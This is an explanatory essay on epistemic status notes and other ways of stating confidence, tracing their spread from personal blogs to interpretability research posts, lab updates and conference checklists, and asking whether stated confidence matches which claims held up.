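# Epistemic status notes in interpretability research, and whether stated confidence matches what lasts

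## What is an epistemic status note, and where did it come from?

An epistemic status note is a short statement, usually at the top of a blog or forum post, of how sure the author is of what follows and on what basis. Bloggers began using these notes in the early 2010s. The notes have since become familiar in interpretability research, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, where much new work appears first on forums and AI companies' websites. Researchers in the field also write conference papers, where they express caution through hedged wording, limitations sections and checklists. In both forms, they advise readers how far to rely on a claim, and later research makes it possible to check that advice.

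In March 2023, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda put an epistemic status note on a forum post about Othello-GPT, a small network that other researchers had trained to play legal moves in the board game Othello. He wrote that the core results came from about 20 hours of work, though the write-up had taken much longer. He was confident in those results to the level of "hot damn, check out this graph", but thought some of the finer details probably contained errors. Readers could infer that the main results deserved more trust than the details, and that the work had not had months of checking. Later in the post, Nanda said the weakest part of the investigation was the experiments that edited the network's internal representation of the board. These needed some fiddling with settings, and he had tried them only on individual cases.

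Six months later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) presented the finding in a workshop paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The abstract contains an ordinary academic hedge (a certain way of reading the network "may be" simple yet powerful) but nothing about hours worked or errors expected. Nanda considered the paper more rigorous than the post, but terser and less fun.

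### From belief tags to free text

The practice goes back at least to a pseudonymous blogger called muflax, who marked the texts on their site to show whether they still believed them, believed them in part, or had never believed them. *Epistemic State* (muflax, 2011), a page last modified in September 2011 and itself marked "believed", explains that a writer who changes their mind may want to keep old texts, but readers will assume the writer still endorses them unless they are marked. The markers did not give probabilities or describe evidence.

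Gwern Branwen, an essayist who revises long pages over many years, turned the markers into a scale. In *About This Website*, he says he stole the idea from muflax. He kept the labels for writing that makes no ordinary claims, such as "log" for plain records and "fiction", and replaced the others with eight words from the Kesselman List of Estimative Words: certain, highly likely, likely, possible, unlikely, highly unlikely, remote and impossible. Branwen uses them for how well supported an essay is, or for how likely its overall ideas are to be right, a distinction people were still arguing about years later. Separate tags give a page's state of completion and its importance on a scale from 0 to 10. His 2026 *Style guide* still prescribes the Kesselman words for probabilities, and otherwise "unhedged" prose.

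The blogger Scott Alexander dropped the scale. His 2014 Slate Star Codex post about fashion and politics, *Right Is The New Left*, opens with the status "very speculative and not necessarily endorsed", though this may not be his first such note. He adds that he offers the post more as self-therapy than as a position he would defend to the death. The evidence that he got the idea from Branwen is weaker than the evidence for the previous step, which comes from Branwen himself. It rests on a 2018 comment by a user called quanticle on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. According to quanticle, Alexander loosened Branwen's tags into free text, which he used mainly as a disclaimer on wildly speculative posts, and other writers then took the free form as permission to be witty.

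People copied both versions on their personal sites. Issa Rice adopted the eight words almost unchanged, and Rice's page *Belief* confirms that Branwen's version came from muflax's. Chris Krycho added free-text notes to his website and announced them in *Epistemic Status*, a post he marked "extremely confident". He credited LessWrong, Slate Star Codex and the blogger Sarah Constantin.

### What a note can contain

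*Epistemic status*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes its definition from Urban Dictionary, a site where users define slang. By that definition, a note covers how confident the author is, how much reputation the author would stake on the post, and what sorts of tests the thesis has passed. The explainer also suggests disclosing any biases, such as funding from the organisation under discussion, and the argument that actually persuaded the author, which may not be the one that takes up most of the post. Readers may also want to know about relevant expertise, hours spent, and who gave feedback and whether they agreed.

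In one of the explainer's examples, an author writing about information security consulting disclosed that they had one year in a junior role and experience of five projects, and that a handful of other consultants had supported their view. Another author reported that they had worked for about five hours on the original post and three on editing it. Long posts can have separate notes for different sections, since an author's confidence may vary between them.

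Notes also affect what people publish. Rice argues that putting a text on one's own site normally implies believing it strongly enough to publish it, so writers hold back ideas that they find interesting but doubt. A one-line note removes that implication. Devon Zuegel writes in *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* that stating her lack of confidence let her publish pieces she had not polished. This complicates any comparison with journals and conferences, because posts with notes will include ideas that would never have reached a reviewer. A higher failure rate among these posts need not mean that the writers had worse judgment.

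LessWrong users have disagreed about whether an epistemic status note reports the author's confidence or the reasons for it. In one exchange, a user who favored reasons argued that "It's written in a textbook" is an epistemic status even though it gives no probability, and that it lets readers form their own estimate instead of adopting the author's. The same user pointed out that none of the examples in the Effective Altruism Forum explainer contains a probability. Another user replied that ten of the twelve examples still mention confidence or uncertainty, and that authors should state probabilities where they can, because otherwise no one can check whether the things they call 25% likely happen a quarter of the time.

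Ten is a generous count. Seven of the twelve use a word such as "confident", "uncertain" or "plausible", and the rest describe effort, data, mood or motive. The explainer's examples therefore don't fully support either side's account of what people write. The disagreement matters more for how a note can be used later. "Twenty hours of work" may be the most useful thing a reader learns from Nanda's note, since it does not depend on Nanda's judgement of his own work, but later results cannot show it to be right or wrong. A stated probability can be scored against later results, but it does depend on the writer's judgement.

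### The 2018 proposal for a status field

In August 2018 Raemon (2018), a member of the team that runs LessWrong, proposed building epistemic status notes into the site. The post, *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, described two fields on the submission form, one for free text and one with four choices: "Empty", for older posts and those that fit no category; "Exploratory", for brainstorming; "My Best Guess", for ideas ready for serious criticism; and "Authoritative", for strong claims with evidence that others could inspect. The labels were partly meant to guide commenters, who were to respond more playfully to exploratory posts. Raemon labelled the proposal "My best guess" and, in a separate line on effort, reported discussing it with two or three people, each of whom had liked the idea.

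Raemon wanted to keep the site's reputation for sound reasoning without discouraging people from posting half-formed ideas. A second motive, which came out in the comments, was to let people write boldly, because some think better that way. Readers had recently complained about a post by Constantin that sounded much more confident than she was, and a separate field would let writers state their confidence without toning down their prose.

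The commenters argued about fixed categories. quanticle supported the proposal only if authors had to pick from a list, because fixed terms would let readers compare posts and let software filter them, whereas free text had produced statuses like "Casual". quanticle answered the objection that a list loses nuance by saying that this hurts the writer but the list helps the reader. Vladimir Nesov compared the list to a multiple-choice test in which every answer is slightly wrong. Adam Zerner defended even "Casual", since a reader can infer from it that the author did little research and has middling confidence. Said Achmiz replied that such inferences depend on a shared culture, which Achmiz often lacked despite having read the site from its beginning. Gordon Seidoh Worley disliked the whole idea and thought authors should address their doubts in the body of the text.

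As a compromise, quanticle would accept a short explanation, of perhaps 140 characters, after the author had chosen a category. Another member of the team, habryka, said this was roughly the plan. A user also asked whether anyone had tried the four labels on a sample of existing posts, and Raemon had not.

Achmiz had some support in the thread from a reader called Slider, who found the notes on random posts confusing and felt unable to take part. Nanda's note, written five years later in free text, is a stronger argument for the other side. The label "My Best Guess" would understate his confidence in the main result and overstate it in the details. No single label would fit both, because confidence applies to individual claims and a post usually makes several. Raemon mentioned a separate idea that would have addressed this problem, which was to let authors mark individual claims and attach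 probabilities, and let other users add their own.

### What interpretability researchers study

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey by researchers from AI companies, non-profits and universities, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms underlying neural networks' capabilities. Nanda described it more briefly, in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, as "using the internals of a model to understand it". The internals are numbers. A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of values, called activations. Researchers can read every value and still not know what any of them means.

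A *feature* is a property of the input that the network is said to represent, often as a direction in its activations. If x is the list of activations and d is a direction of unit length, x · d is the strength of the feature on that input. One result on Othello-GPT looked like evidence against features as directions. Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained the network, used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from the activations. A linear probe, which can only use fixed directions, got the state of a square (black, white or empty) wrong 20.4% of the time, while a non-linear probe got it wrong 1.7% of the time.

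Nanda found that the network represents a piece as "mine" or "theirs" rather than by colour, the property the researchers had been probing for. Because the network plays both colours in turn, a black piece is "mine" on one move and "theirs" on the next. The sign along the "mine"/"theirs" direction flips each time, so no fixed direction can represent "black". Probes for "mine" and "theirs" worked well. Reversing the sign for one square also made the network choose moves that were legal on the altered board, which suggests that it uses the representation.

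A *circuit* is a set of connected components that carry out a task together. In Othello-GPT, one circuit might work out the board from the list of moves, and another might pick legal moves from the board.

*Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. If few features are active at once, they interfere little with one another. Because features overlap, one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which makes neurons a poor unit for explanation.

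Researchers built *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) to undo this overlap. Christopher Potts, in *Methodological disaster zone*, describes the idea: a second, small network maps the activations x to a much longer list h in which only a few entries are active, then rebuilds x as a weighted sum,

x ≈ h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ.

Each direction dᵢ is a candidate feature, and hᵢ is its strength on a given input. A common training objective is to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|h₁| + … + |hₘ|), where x̂ is the reconstruction of x and λ sets the weight of the penalty on active entries. This objective rewards accurate, sparse reconstruction, but it does not measure whether the resulting directions are the ones the network itself uses.

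To find out what a component does, researchers intervene on it. In an *ablation*, they remove its activity, for example by setting it to zero or to its average, and measure how the output changes. In *activation patching*, they replace its activity with activity from another input. For example, they could run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save the activations, and insert one of them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model becomes more likely to output "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. These tests give stronger evidence than probes, which can detect information the network never uses, but they can also mislead. In Othello-GPT, Nanda saw signs that a late layer adjusted its output to compensate when he patched an earlier part. If this happens, removing an important component may seem to have little effect.

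### Why the work appears on forums first

Speed is the plainest reason. Sharkey and colleagues posted their survey in January 2025, and a journal published it in September. Forum exchanges move faster. One example concerns activation oracles, which are language models that researchers train to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. The original work came out as a paper, a report on Anthropic's site titled *Activation Oracles*, and a thread on X. A LessWrong post, also titled *Activation Oracles*, reproduced the thread. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, on the same forum, Arya Jakkli then reported that 49.4% of the answers in one set of tests were generic, but acknowledged that the evaluation itself might have been at fault. Another post, *Building better activation oracles*, described a short research project on two of Jakkli's complaints, vague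 answers and false ones.

Forums also have room for material that papers tend to cut. Nanda's three-part write-up included conjectures, open questions, and an account of how he got started and what the confusing intermediate results looked like. Jakkli's post mostly reported a negative result, of interest chiefly to people thinking of using the tool. Some of those people already read the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems safe whose posts also appear on LessWrong, and they can reply in the comments. But no referee reviews a forum post before it is published, so the first assessment of its reliability that readers see is usually the author's own.

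## How do interpretability posts and lab reports state their confidence?

Interpretability authors state their confidence in six main ways. Some apply to a whole text and others to a single claim, and later evidence can contradict some much more easily than others.

| Form | Applies to | What the author commits to | What could show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text note | Usually the whole post | Whatever the sentence states, such as a level of confidence or hours of work | Little, if the wording is vague |
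| Blanket disclaimer | Everything on the page | The work is immature | Almost nothing |
| Label, such as "interim research report" | A whole post or series | The work is unfinished | At most, the lack of a follow-up |
| Grade for each claim | One claim | Some claims have better support than others | Low-graded claims outlasting high-graded ones |
| Numerical probability | One event | A number | The outcomes of many such forecasts |
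| List of open questions | A research area | The questions are unanswered and worth asking | An existing answer, or a false premise |

### Free-text notes

In June 2024 Jake Mendel opened Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* with the note "Decently confident that the ideas here are directionally correct". He added that he had been thinking along these lines for a while, that many people had had similar thoughts before him, and that he had not made his best case for some of his views. He argued that superposition alone does not explain how features are arranged. The directions for the days of the week lie around a circle in the right order, and maps of SAE features have a rich structure. If features overlapped only because the network lacked room, their exact positions should carry little information.

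"Directionally correct" is hard to prove wrong. Mendel described three ways the field might go, and he would be right in all of them: researchers might explain the leftover structure case by case, add a theory on top of superposition, or replace superposition altogether. He would be wrong only if the positions turned out not to matter. He took a greater risk of being wrong when he put "quite substantial probability" on replacement, but he gave no number. A LessWrong user who later reviewed the post wrote that it "holds up pretty well".

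Some authors use the note to warn readers about the tone of a post. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie began the August 2023 critique *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* by claiming to be well versed in the subject, but also admitted to having "erred on the side of making claims that were too strong" so that readers could disagree about precise points. Raemon had wanted a status field partly for such bold writing. But Segerie's readers can't tell from the note which claims are overstated, or by how much.

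Other posts open with a note that doesn't say how confident the writer is. In August 2024 Lewis Smith began *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* by disclosing that he worked on Google DeepMind's interpretability team and that the views were his own. The hypothesis is, roughly, that a network's representations consist entirely of the kind of features SAEs look for. Smith put his hedge in the title instead, but in a later review of the post he wrote that he should have been "a bit more confident" and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title.

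*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, published by Apollo Research in January 2025, also puts its hedge in the title and has no status note at the top. When a commenter suggested that the post contained no knockdown argument, one of the authors agreed and said this was why the title does not say "is doomed". All of the caution is in the word "may", which no later result can contradict.

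The post's summary is easier to check. Its central claim is that methods which break up activations in isolation seem "likely" to find features of the activations rather than features the model uses in its computations. An earlier comment from 2024, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, raised nearly the same problem, and its author was "worried (though not confident)" about it. The post's wording is stronger, but this doesn't show that the evidence had grown, because different people may use "likely" and "worried" differently.

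By April 2024, epistemic status notes were familiar enough to parody. *A selection of randomly selected SAE features* has the status "self-evident", followed by a promise of "clearly highly researcher-independent" features.

### Recent posts, and how common the notes are

Four LessWrong posts on interpretability from mid to late November 2026 open without a labelled epistemic status note. nuppal (2026) defines superposition in *Tracing Feature Circuits* and then moves on to the method. testingthewaters (2026) hedges within sentences in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, for example by calling it "fairly reasonable" to think that some recent results on open models would transfer to companies' private models.

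*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) comes closest to having a traditional epistemic status note. In the introduction, CarolusRenniusVitellius writes that their view changed substantially while they were writing the essay, and calls the third part an "incomplete synthesis". These comments help readers see where the essay is weakest, but a search for "epistemic status" would miss them.

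At the other extreme, tsogt, in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, states flatly that the platonic representation hypothesis "is right". The hypothesis is that different models converge on similar representations of the world. The post links near the top to a report from Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text. The report can help readers judge who wrote the post, but it doesn't show how sure the author is.

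No one appears to have published a count of how many interpretability posts include a status note. These four posts can't be used to estimate that number, since they were published within about two weeks and received few votes.

RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of announcements from Anthropic's interpretability site, has 55 entries up to early July 2026. Nineteen are *Circuits Updates*, a series with a standing disclaimer. The announcements describe four others as a "preliminary note" and two as an "informal note". That makes 25 of the 55 by a rough count, though the total also includes software, videos and exercises. All four preliminary notes date from October 2024 to February 2025, so the label seems to have been used only in that period.

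### Labels

On the forums, authors often put a status label in the title. A July 2024 post about GPT-2, an older language model, begins with "[Interim research report]", as does an earlier report on sparse autoencoders. The word "interim" suggests that a fuller account will follow. Readers can check whether it did, but a follow-up may contradict the first report rather than confirm it.

Google DeepMind's team groups posts on LessWrong under the heading "GDM Interp Progress Updates". The series includes negative experimental results on sparse autoencoders and a change of strategy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) announced that change, from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. An experiment and a strategy can fail in very different ways, and the label "progress update" doesn't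 indicate how confident the team is in either.

A post with a modest label can also make bold claims. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, labeled an "informal research essay and working hypothesis". In it, Cammarata argues that much of the field misread its best-known evidence for superposition. The early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. According to Cammarata, ordinary improvements to the architecture make 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with no change in model size or training data.

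Other researchers can test that figure but not the phrase "working hypothesis". It is unclear whether the phrase applies to the figure, to the explanation of it, or only to the wider conclusion that networks in general are "already clean".

### The lab-meeting disclaimer

In its January 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic asked readers to give the results about as much weight as a colleague's brief remarks "at a lab meeting", and not to expect the standard of a finished paper. It said some items were early work it expected to publish more on, while others were minor points that would probably never become papers.

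The wording has hardly changed since. In September 2025 Anthropic added "In these monthly updates" at the start. The disclaimers from November 2025 and from May, June and October 2026 match the one from January 2024. On its main website, Anthropic used the disclaimer as the entire summary of the August 2024 update.

Anthropic's April 2024 update advises readers to treat its contents like results shared at a lab meeting, but those contents vary widely. They include hiring plans, a study of how SAE training improves with more computing power, and a detailed training recipe with results from nine runs. There is also an essay on caloric theory, the discarded idea that heat is a fluid, in which Tom Henighan writes that the superposition hypothesis may well be disproven too. The lab-meeting advice is of little use to someone deciding whether to apply for a job, and Anthropic separately warned that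 the hiring plans might change.

Some of the research was also more careful than the disclaimer suggests. In September 2025, Anthropic's researchers asked why English and French versions of a text activated more of the same features as the text got longer. The model might have been building up a richer understanding, or stray activations might have inflated the score. If stray activations were the cause, the first and last sentences of a paragraph should have scored about the same, but the researchers found more overlap in the last sentences. When they compared unrelated sentences, they found less overlap in the last sentences than in the first, which also fitted the richer-understanding explanation.

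In 2026 Anthropic's disclaimer, which asks readers not to treat the results like a mature paper, became harder to take literally. The June update includes the disclaimer but summarises and links to a full paper on SAEs trained on the average of a model's activations over a whole turn of conversation, instead of on each word or word fragment. An AI judge preferred the resulting features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were worse at picking out one turn from ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary SAE features. The October update briefly introduces the J++ lens, a tool for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers, and links to a longer post, code and a demonstration.

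The bigger problem is that the disclaimer lowers confidence in every result by the same amount. Two of Anthropic's results from January 2024 later fared very differently. One was Ghost Grads, a method for reviving "dead" SAE features, which never activate and so waste computing power. Anthropic wrote that it worked "significantly better" than the previous method and often left no dead features. The other was a finding that large models contain features for the same concept in many languages. Anthropic called these features "preliminary".

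Anthropic later added a line above the Ghost Grads item saying that its views had changed. By April it had stopped using the method, having seen no improvement in loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The work on multilingual features continued, and the team returned to the subject in a major report in March 2025. Anthropic therefore dropped the idea that it had worded more confidently. Two items are too few to support a general rule, but the disclaimer could not have helped a reader choose between them.

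Narrower statements of confidence help readers more. In the same update, the researchers list features from a small eight-layer language model and call their confidence in the descriptions "moderate", lower than for features they had inspected in detail in an earlier paper. Readers can infer from this which set of descriptions to trust more, and why. The researchers also compare the labels to a biologist's field notes, and warn that the list is not a random sample because they had been looking for features relevant to safety.

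Anthropic does not use the disclaimer everywhere. The January 2024 update included an item on the team's priorities, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) covers the same subject in a separate post without the disclaimer. On another Anthropic site, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer "of the cases we sampled", which limits the claim to that sample.

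### Grades and probabilities

Some reports grade each claim separately, so readers don't have to discount every claim equally. The best-known example is a table Anthropic's researchers published in March 2022, which rates their evidence on induction heads, components that help a model continue repeated patterns. Nanda's Othello-GPT note similarly separates the main results from the finer details in one sentence. Grades like these imply that claims with strong grades will last better than those with weak ones, and they are useful to readers only if that happens.

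Numerical probabilities are more exact than verbal ones and much rarer. In 2024 Stephen Casper, who wrote a series of posts on whether interpretability tools are useful to engineers, gave a probability for each of several things that forthcoming papers on sparse autoencoders might do. Readers can score these numbers against what happened, unlike Mendel's "quite substantial probability". A single outcome is still weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate, because something with a 30% chance of happening often happens. Scoring also requires a clear rule for deciding whether the event took place.

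### Lists of open questions

Authors can also show the limits of what they know by publishing open questions. In December 2022, Nanda began a series called *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, aimed mainly at newcomers. Each post covers one area, such as superposition or image models, explains why it matters, and then gives advice and a list of problems.

Nanda graded the problems by difficulty. An A problem might take someone with a little training between a few days and two weeks, a B problem at least several weeks, and a C problem two or three months. D problems were ambitious ideas that he had only roughly worked out. He called the grades, especially the time estimates, very rough, subjective guesses. Anyone who recorded how long the problems took could still check the estimates as forecasts.

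The questions also contain claims. One states that a small network learning five-digit addition goes through a separate sudden change for each digit, then asks why. Someone who repeated the experiment and found no such changes would disprove the premise without answering the question. Another asks whether anyone can use the weights of a one-layer language model to work out how an interpretable neuron operates. Nanda added that, to his knowledge, no one had done this, a claim other researchers could check at the time.

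The problems were separate and numbered, so people could track them. Jay Bailey put them in a *Spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability* so that researchers could sort them and avoid duplicating work. A play-money prediction market, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?*, opened in July 2023, when the list showed existing work on only 12 problems. At one point traders put the eventual share at 23%, or 46 problems. Despite its title, the market counted any problem with existing work listed against it, so an unsuccessful attempt could count.

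The list went out of date because Nanda's judgement of which questions were worth asking changed. Such a count would not show this, since the questions could all have been sound and still unanswered. In July 2024, after Apollo Research published a list of 45 newer project ideas, Nanda commented that his own was "SO out of date" and agreed to add a warning. In the warning, dated 19 July, he wrote that he no longer recommends the list as a reliable source of problems worth working on, and pointed out that it does not discuss sparse autoencoders.

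Lists of open problems can also disclose doubts that are less obvious elsewhere. In January 2024, Anthropic's researchers offered some open problems as "off-the-cuff" suggestions. One was to build a small model that demonstrably learns to represent information without superposition, to produce alternatives to the hypothesis behind much of the team's own work. Sharkey and colleagues, including Nanda, later wrote a much more formal list for their survey.

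Checking a list years later takes judgement even when the items look concrete. In a retrospective on Richard Ngo's 2022 list of conceptual research projects in AI alignment, the reviewer knew of no work on one item. Another item was to list papers that new research engineers should replicate. The reviewer counted it as done because introductory courses now fill that role, but conceded that the match was not exact.

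### Casper's five tiers of rigor

Casper also proposed a way to grade interpretability work that leaves the author's confidence out of it. His five tiers, from 2024, depend on what researchers have demonstrated:

1. **Pontification.** Researchers look at some results and assert an interpretation, or claim success by definition.
2. **Basic science.** They use the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and confirm it.
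3. **Streetlight or toy demos.** They accomplish a useful kind of task, but in a toy setting or on a hand-picked case.
4. **Useful engineering.** They show that an interpretability tool can compete with other methods on a useful task, or do something the others cannot.
5. **Net safety benefit.** They show that the tool reduces risk more than it helps to make AI systems more capable.

Casper put Golden Gate Claude in the third tier. Anthropic had made this version of Claude keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge by strengthening one feature. He thought research had barely reached the fourth tier, with a 2023 study in which Schut and colleagues found new concepts in the play of the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to strong human players. Potts had suggested another candidate, a family of methods for adjusting a model's representations, but Casper thought interpretability's main contribution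 to them was inspiration. He knew of nothing in the fifth tier.

A reader can dispute a tier by examining the work, without knowing how confident the author felt. For example, Nanda's Othello-GPT result fits the second tier because editing the network's representation of a square changed its moves as his interpretation predicted.

However, the tiers combine the strength of the evidence with the usefulness of the result. If many teams confirmed an account of a circuit but no one found a use for it, it would stay in the second tier, below a hand-picked, unreplicated demonstration of something useful.

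## How do conference papers express caution?

Conference papers rarely open with a statement of how sure their authors are. Conference organizers set rules for limitations sections and checklists but leave most of the wording of claims to the authors.

### Hedges and boosters

The linguist Ken Hyland used interviews and 240 research articles, 30 from each of eight disciplines, to study how academics word their claims. The devices he studied include hedges and boosters. A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may" or "suggests", and a *booster* is one that strengthens a claim, such as "clearly" or "demonstrates".

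Writers hedge both to express doubt and to acknowledge that readers might interpret the evidence differently. The word "suggests" leaves more room to disagree than "clearly" does. These habits also vary between disciplines, which Hyland, in *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge*, attributed to each discipline's conventions about knowledge and about how writers should address their readers. Someone from another field can therefore misjudge how confident an author is.

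A recent interpretability finding shows how much the wording can vary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the usual measures of SAE quality can tell a fully trained SAE from one with some parts fixed at random values, or held close to them. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing a model's behavior they scored 0.73, against 0.72. An author could state the conclusion at three strengths:

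- Hedged: "These results suggest that current metrics may not be enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features."
- Plain: "Current metrics are not enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features."
- Boosted: "These results clearly demonstrate that current metrics are wholly inadequate to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features."

Korznikov and colleagues write in their abstract that their results "show" that current metrics are insufficient, but in their introduction that their findings "suggest" it. The evidence is the same in both places, and their confidence presumably is too, so a reader shouldn't infer much from either verb.

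Other changes to the sentence would matter more. "SAEs do not learn meaningful features" contains no booster but goes well beyond the evidence, because a test that can't separate trained SAEs from partly random ones doesn't show that the trained ones learned nothing. A writer can also narrow a claim without hedging it. The researchers ran these comparisons on three layers across two language models, and including that in the sentence would be more informative than adding "may".

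### The NeurIPS and ACL rules

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 and required broader impact statements in 2020. For the 2021 conference, the organizers built on both with a single paper checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that they wanted authors to think about problems with their work while writing, and at least document the ones they could not fix.

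Two questions in NeurIPS's *Checklist* (2021) concern caution directly. Authors had to say whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope", and whether they had described the limitations of their work. Both questions remain in the 2026 version. In its current guidelines, NeurIPS adds that claims should reflect how far the results are likely to generalize. Authors may mention a more ambitious goal as motivation if they make clear that they have not reached it.

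Authors answer each question on the NeurIPS checklist with "yes", "no" or "NA", and can add a short justification. "No" is usually not a reason to reject a paper. But on the question about limitations, "NA" means that the paper has none and "no" means that it has some that it doesn't discuss, so neither answer is attractive. NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they lack the checklist. In 2021, accepted papers could leave the checklist out of the final version, but NeurIPS now publishes it with the paper.

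NeurIPS encourages a separate limitations section but does not require one. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences cover language technology, is stricter. Authors submit to its conferences through a shared reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, which lists interpretability among its subject areas. A section titled "Limitations", placed before the references, was optional until the December 2023 reviewing cycle, when it became mandatory for every paper. The section doesn't count toward the page limit, and the organizers can reject a paper without review for omitting it.

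ACL Rolling Review also forbids new methods, analysis or results in the section. This stops authors from using it as extra space, but an author whose doubts come from a failed side experiment must report the experiment in the main text or leave it out.

ACL authors also have a checklist. The organizers of a 2022 ACL conference added it to the submission process and took much of it from the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, according to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*. ACL Rolling Review can now reject a paper for misleading checklist answers.

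### What reviewers can make authors change

Neither set of rules explicitly gives reviewers authority over an author's wording, but reviewers can influence it because they help decide whether the paper is accepted. A reviewer who thinks a claim is too strong can say so and recommend rejection.

Authors who resubmit a paper to ACL Rolling Review must respond to every weakness and suggestion from the previous reviewers, either by describing a change or by arguing against the reviewer's point. The editors can reject a resubmission that ignores relevant feedback. An author who is asked to weaken a claim can therefore refuse, but must explain why in writing.

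NeurIPS relies more on authors' cooperation. According to its handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), the conference does not let authors submit a revised paper while they are answering reviews, but expects them to update an accepted paper in response to the reviews and discussion. They may change the title and abstract, but not substantially. Unlike ACL Rolling Review, NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, so readers can check whether anyone objected to a claim and whether the authors reworded it.

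### Incentives to overstate and to admit weaknesses

Authors have good reasons to make strong claims. In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers to judge originality and significance as well as quality. Narrowing a claim from language models in general to one layer of one model makes it more accurate but gives reviewers less reason to call it significant. Negative results have to meet a particularly high standard on both criteria, and they have to be surprising.

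But the same guidelines also encourage caution. When judging quality, reviewers consider whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the authors are honest about weaknesses. Beygelzimer and colleagues promised in 2021 that reviewers would be told to reward authors for being open about limitations, and the 2026 handbook repeats the instruction.

NeurIPS acknowledges in its checklist guidelines that authors might fear rejection if they are completely honest about their papers' limitations. It responds that reviewers may find the limitations anyway, which could be worse for the authors, and says it will tell reviewers not to penalize honesty. ACL Rolling Review gives the same reassurance in nearly identical words. These reassurances are evidence that authors have this fear, but they don't show how often reviewers mark down candid papers. Authors also can't know in advance which reviewers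 will follow the instruction.

### How well hedges track perceived certainty

Researchers have often measured how uncertain a text is by counting its hedges. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, checked whether these counts match what readers perceive. They collected about 2,200 statements of scientific findings, half from paper abstracts and half from news reports, and had trained annotators rate how certain each finding sounded on a six-point scale. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

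Pei and Jurgens then counted the hedges in each finding, using a word list from one of Hyland's books, and compared the counts with the ratings. The correlation was moderate (r = 0.55, r² ≈ 0.30), so the number of hedges accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in perceived certainty.

Even that figure may overstate how well the method works, because Pei and Jurgens deliberately included many hedged sentences in their first 1,000 findings. They also trained a simple model to predict certainty from how often each hedge word appeared. On findings it had not seen, its predictions were unrelated to the ratings (r = −0.02). They attribute this largely to how few findings contain hedges. A language model they trained on whole sentences reached an average correlation of 0.63.

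One of their examples, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship," plainly expresses doubt about the cause but contains no hedge from the word list. Findings sounded much less certain when the author was unsure whether an effect was real or what people should do about it, but only slightly less certain when the author was unsure about an exact number or the size of an effect.

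Pei and Jurgens applied their language model to 265,758 findings from 55,178 abstracts. Findings sounded most certain in journals with lower impact factors (a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited). Papers with more authors also sounded more certain. Pei and Jurgens suggest that stricter reviewing at high-impact journals may lead authors to state certainty more precisely, which would fit the idea that reviewers make authors tone down their claims. But they did not compare drafts with published versions, and authors who write more carefully may be more likely to get into high-impact journals.

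### Differences between fields

Shao and Sourati (2025) used the same language model on a far larger scale in *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications*. They first tested five ways of measuring certainty against 949 sentences they had labelled by hand, and Pei and Jurgens's model performed slightly better than the others. They then scored the concluding sentences of abstracts from ten fields, published between 1910 and 2021. Their counts for the fields add up to about 24 million abstracts, including 4.34 million in computer science.

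Shao and Sourati gave each paper the score of its least certain concluding sentence. They reasoned that one doubtful sentence is enough to show that the authors lack confidence in part of their findings, and that averaging would hide that doubt.

Authors in computer science, mathematics, physics, chemistry, electrical engineering and materials science sounded more certain on average than authors in biology, psychology, economics and sociology. Biologists sounded the least certain. Most interpretability authors publish at computing conferences, where confident wording is normal, so a biologist might take "we show" in an interpretability paper as a stronger commitment than the author intended.

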